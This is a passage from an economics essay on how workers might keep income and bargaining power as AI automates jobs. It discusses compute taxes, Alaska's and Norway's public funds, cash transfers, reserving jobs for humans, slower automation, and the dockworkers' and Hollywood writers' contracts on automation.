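A tax on compute would work differently, because it also raises the price of the machine that competes with a worker. In the first bakery example, the baker's outside option was worth 30,000 dollars, and a machine costing 34,000 pushed the wage down to 32,000. If a 10% tax raises the machine's cost to 37,400, an even split gives the baker 33,700. The bakery never buys the machine, so the government collects nothing from it, but the baker earns 1,700 dollars more.

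The drawback is that the tax also makes AI more expensive for people who use it to do their own jobs better. Firms could also rent compute abroad, so a government would have to tax the use of AI, not just domestic data centres, much as it taxes imported goods. The effect on wages helps only people who still have bargaining power, which is a reason to introduce the tax early. If the aim were only to raise revenue, it could start later, provided voters could still get it passed.

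### Public funds and broad ownership

Broad ownership would require a big change, since 42% of people in the United States owned no stock in 2022, according to Trammell and Patel. A public fund could hold shares on everyone's behalf, including shares in private AI firms that small investors can't buy. Two oil funds show how this might work.

Alaska amended its constitution in 1976 to put at least a quarter of its mineral royalties into the Permanent Fund, and has paid every resident a yearly dividend since 1982. The legislature can't spend the fund's principal without a public vote, but it can spend the earnings, and the constitution doesn't guarantee the dividend. In 1999, more than 80% of voters rejected a plan to use some of the earnings for ordinary government spending. In 2016, after oil revenue had collapsed, the governor cut the dividend roughly in half, to $1,022, and the state's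 supreme court upheld the cut.

Norway's fund is far larger and pays nothing directly to individuals. Parliament decides how to spend the money, guided by a rule that limits withdrawals to about 3% of the fund a year. The fund holds more than 300,000 dollars per citizen, so the rule allows about 9,000 dollars each per year. That would pay for a lot of public services but wouldn't replace a typical wage. To have as much per person, the United States would need a fund of about 100 trillion dollars, more than three times its yearly output.

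Both governments also controlled the oil from the start, whereas most AI capital is already in private hands. A government could tax people to buy shares, but if investors already expect automation, the share price will include much of the expected profit. It could instead require every firm to issue new shares to the fund. Since this would also dilute the shares that ordinary households own, the fund would need about 48% of all capital to have the same effect as raising the tax to 53%. At one percentage point a year, that would take 48 years, while the collapse in the example based on Restrepo's model takes 11, so a fund has to start well before workers lose their leverage.

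Whoever controlled a fund that owned nearly half of the economy would have enormous power. Norway limits this danger by investing its fund only abroad and holding small stakes in thousands of companies, but a fund meant to own half of its own country's capital could not follow either rule. Trammell and Patel remark that a society that isn't trying to spread power might as well let the state own everything and share the proceeds, since large pools of capital earn higher returns.

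Giving each person their own shares would spread power further. To undo it, a government would have to take property from millions of owners, though Alaska's experience suggests that it might find a way to reduce the income. People could also sell their shares and spend the money. In an economy with few jobs, a family that did this could never earn its capital back, so Trammell and Patel suggest that the law may have to limit how fast people spend their capital. The limit would protect heirs but leave owners without full control of their property.

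### Cash transfers

Transfers are the quickest way to replace income. In the spring of 2020, the US government began paying most adults $1,200 within about three weeks of passing the law. In 2021 it sent parents up to $300 a month per child, and child poverty, by a measure that counts such benefits, fell to 5.2% that year. Congress then let the payments lapse, even though most parents had jobs and could vote. Other pandemic aid ended too, and child poverty rose to 12.4% in 2022.

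The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found no overall fall in employment from Alaska's dividend, although it led more people to work part-time. The dividend is only a thousand dollars or two a year, so this is weak evidence of how people would respond to an income large enough to live on. But the common objection that transfers will make people stop working would matter much less if the economy no longer needed their work.

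The dependence on political consent is a more serious problem. Some transfers have lasted, such as Social Security, the American public pension system, which dates from 1935. Franklin Roosevelt defended its payroll tax by arguing that people who had paid for their pensions would have a right to them that no politician could scrap. That protection comes from wages, and people who have never had a job can't claim to have paid for their income, so supporters of a universal payment would need some other basis for it, such as a share in a fund.

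Trammell and Patel are more optimistic that people can keep the political power to secure transfers. People can have power because they are needed for production or because they can destroy things, and technology may make the ability to destroy widespread. Trammell and Patel compare power to physical fitness, which people used to get from work and now get at the gym. They think it should be possible to design a system that gives people enough power to demand a say but not enough to bring down society. They don't describe such a system, and it is hard to imagine a government deliberately giving its citizens the means to threaten it.

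A government can start transfers in weeks, so they don't have to be in place before workers' leverage falls. But citizens need to be able to force the government to start them and to keep paying them. A constitutional right to an income would help somewhat, if courts remained independent.

### Slower automation and reserved jobs

Korinek and Suh estimate what workers would gain, and the economy would lose, if a government limited automation to make wages grow as fast as possible. They use their simulation in which machines can do everything after 20 years. The government wouldn't restrict automation for the first 14 years, because automation raises wages at first. After that, it would reserve some tasks for people even though machines could do them. Wages would then keep growing exponentially instead of collapsing.

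Limiting automation too much would also hurt workers. With the numbers Korinek and Suh use, wages eventually grow fastest, at 18% a year, if the fraction of tasks reserved for people shrinks by 9% a year. If it shrinks half as fast, wages grow only 9% a year, because too few machines support people's productivity. Wages also grow 9% a year if it shrinks by 13.5%, because people then run out of tasks too quickly. A government would have to know roughly which rate makes wages grow fastest, and the numbers needed to work that out aren't readily available for real economies.

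The lost output is small at first. But the slower economy builds less capital, which leaves it less able to build more, so the gap widens until the economy produces only a small fraction of what it could have. By then, voters might prefer to automate fully and share the proceeds, if they trusted the government to share them. By forgoing full automation, they give up the extra output but avoid having to rely on that trust. Rival countries that automated fully would also become far richer, and possibly far stronger.

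Some economists argue that workers should want better AI rather than slower AI. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) gives the example of computers, which do a vast amount of work so cheaply that business investment in them peaks at about 4% of US output. Most spending goes to things that are still hard to do. Machines have cut the farm price of corn to about 10 cents a pound, but a pound of corn chips costs about $4, largely because people still have to process, deliver and sell them. The worst case for workers is a machine only slightly better than a person, because it replaces them without making anything much cheaper.

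As the essay accepts, this argument works only while some necessary tasks still need people. It conflicts less with Korinek and Suh's policy than it seems to, because under that policy the government restricts which tasks machines may do, not how well they do them. The government could allow a machine to process corn for almost nothing and still reserve other work for people.

The speed of automation also matters for people who have to change jobs. In 1830, English farm labourers who had lost their winter work to threshing machines rioted and destroyed the machines. There were few or no riots in areas with plenty of other jobs. A slower transition gives people more time to find other jobs, if they exist.

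#### Jobs that only people may do

Korinek and Suh list judges, lawmakers and priests among the jobs that society may want to reserve for humans. Together, these three make up well under 1% of American employment, too few jobs to support many people's income. But judges and lawmakers, like police officers and soldiers, can refuse to go along with a government that abuses its power. Reserving these jobs may therefore preserve more human influence than reserving many more warehouse jobs would.

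These jobs may not stay reserved for humans. Korinek and Suh cite a 2023 paper by Korinek and Megan Juelfs, who expect pressure to replace human judges if AI becomes clearly fairer and more consistent. Robots may also become so lifelike that people can't tell them from humans, but this hardly matters for judges, whom governments appoint by name. Letting AI advise and check human judges, while leaving them the power to decide, would partly address the pressure to replace them, but only if they sometimes disagree with the AI.

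Governments should pass such laws before they automate these jobs, because a government with obedient machines in its courts and police has little reason to bring people back. General limits on automation could take effect later, since the simulation doesn't need them until year 14, but by then workers may be too weak to get them passed.

### Union contracts on automation

Unions can negotiate some of these limits without a law. In October 2024, dockworkers shut down container shipping on the US East and Gulf Coasts for three days. The contract they approved the following February raises their top hourly wage from $39 to $63 over six years. It also contains some of the most detailed automation rules in any American industry.

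The *Master Contract* between the port employers' alliance (USMX) and the International Longshoremen's Association bans fully automated terminals and equipment until 30 September 2030. It also bans cranes that unload ships by remote control. Employers must agree on staffing with the union before introducing other new technology that affects jobs. If local talks fail after 120 days, the dispute goes to a joint committee and then to an arbitrator, whose decision is final. An employer that breaks the rules pays $10,000 a day, and the union may stop work if the employer refuses to admit the violation.

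The contract allows some automation. At a terminal in New Jersey, semi-automated cranes let employers assign several machines to one worker, who lifts and places containers by video, according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*. The contract requires at least one operator for each new crane of this kind whenever the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time, but existing cranes keep their current staffing. Virginia's port was planning to add 36 semi-automated cranes to the 116 it already had.

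Employers say such rules are making American ports fall behind more automated ones in Rotterdam, Dubai and Singapore (Fortune, 2025). The lost efficiency is a real cost, and customers pay part of it. But Labor Notes points out that employers want automation partly to weaken strikes, so a union that accepted it for the sake of efficiency would lose some of its bargaining power in later negotiations.

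An older part of the contract may be a better model for an automated economy. When shipping containers began to replace piece-by-piece loading, the union won a "container royalty". Employers have paid it since 1960, and today two royalties of $1 per ton each supplement dockworkers' pay. At a port that moves 10 million tons of this cargo a year, the two come to $20 million, or $10,000 each for 2,000 workers. Other royalties help pay for healthcare. Because the payment depends on cargo and not on hours worked, it doesn't shrink when machines do more of the work.

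The royalty has outlasted the jobs it was meant to compensate for by more than half a century, which suggests that people can turn temporary leverage into lasting income. But it has needed defending, because until the new contract, employers capped the tonnage and kept half of the royalties above the limit. The money also goes to people who still work in the ports, not to those who would have worked there without containers.

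#### The Hollywood writers

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) won its first rules on AI in 2023, after a strike of nearly five months. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises them. Studios can't require writers to use AI, and they have to disclose any AI-generated material they give to a writer. AI also doesn't count as a writer, so a studio can't generate a screenplay, hire someone to fix it and pay only the lower fee for a rewrite. The studio has to treat that person as the screenplay's first writer.

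These rules protect the pay for each job but not the number of jobs. In the 2023–24 season, television writing jobs fell 42%, from 3,138 to 1,819, according to TheWrap's *TV Writing Jobs Fell 42% in the Year After Hollywood Strikes*. The union blamed cable cancellations, fewer streaming series and the studios' slowness to settle the strike. It didn't list AI, so the fall doesn't show that the AI rules failed, but it does show that such rules can do little for writers who aren't hired.

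It probably also weakened the writers in their next negotiations. The 2026 contract keeps the AI rules, but most minimum rates rise only about 11% over four years. Studios that license scripts to train commercial AI systems must now notify the union, which can ask to discuss payment. The WGA's summary mentions no guaranteed payment.

#### Contracts or general bargaining power

Few other workers could copy the dockworkers, who number about 20,000 and control a bottleneck in world trade. Few workers in American private firms even belong to a union. Bivens and Zipperer therefore want governments to strengthen all workers by making it easier to form unions, improving unemployment insurance and keeping unemployment low. They support clauses on AI in union contracts but think that laws aimed at particular technologies mostly address the wrong problem. In the mid-2010s, for instance, many employers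 used software that rejected anyone who had been out of work for six months. Banning it would have helped some of those applicants but hurt other unemployed people, because there were too few jobs for all of them.

Low unemployment and a right to organise help workers as long as employers need people, but they don't help much if machines can fill vacancies and keep production going during a strike. So stronger bargaining rights have to come early, and workers then have to use them to win something that doesn't depend on being needed, such as a royalty or shares. The dockworkers' next chance comes when their contract expires in 2030, and what they can win will depend on how much cargo the ports can move without them by then.
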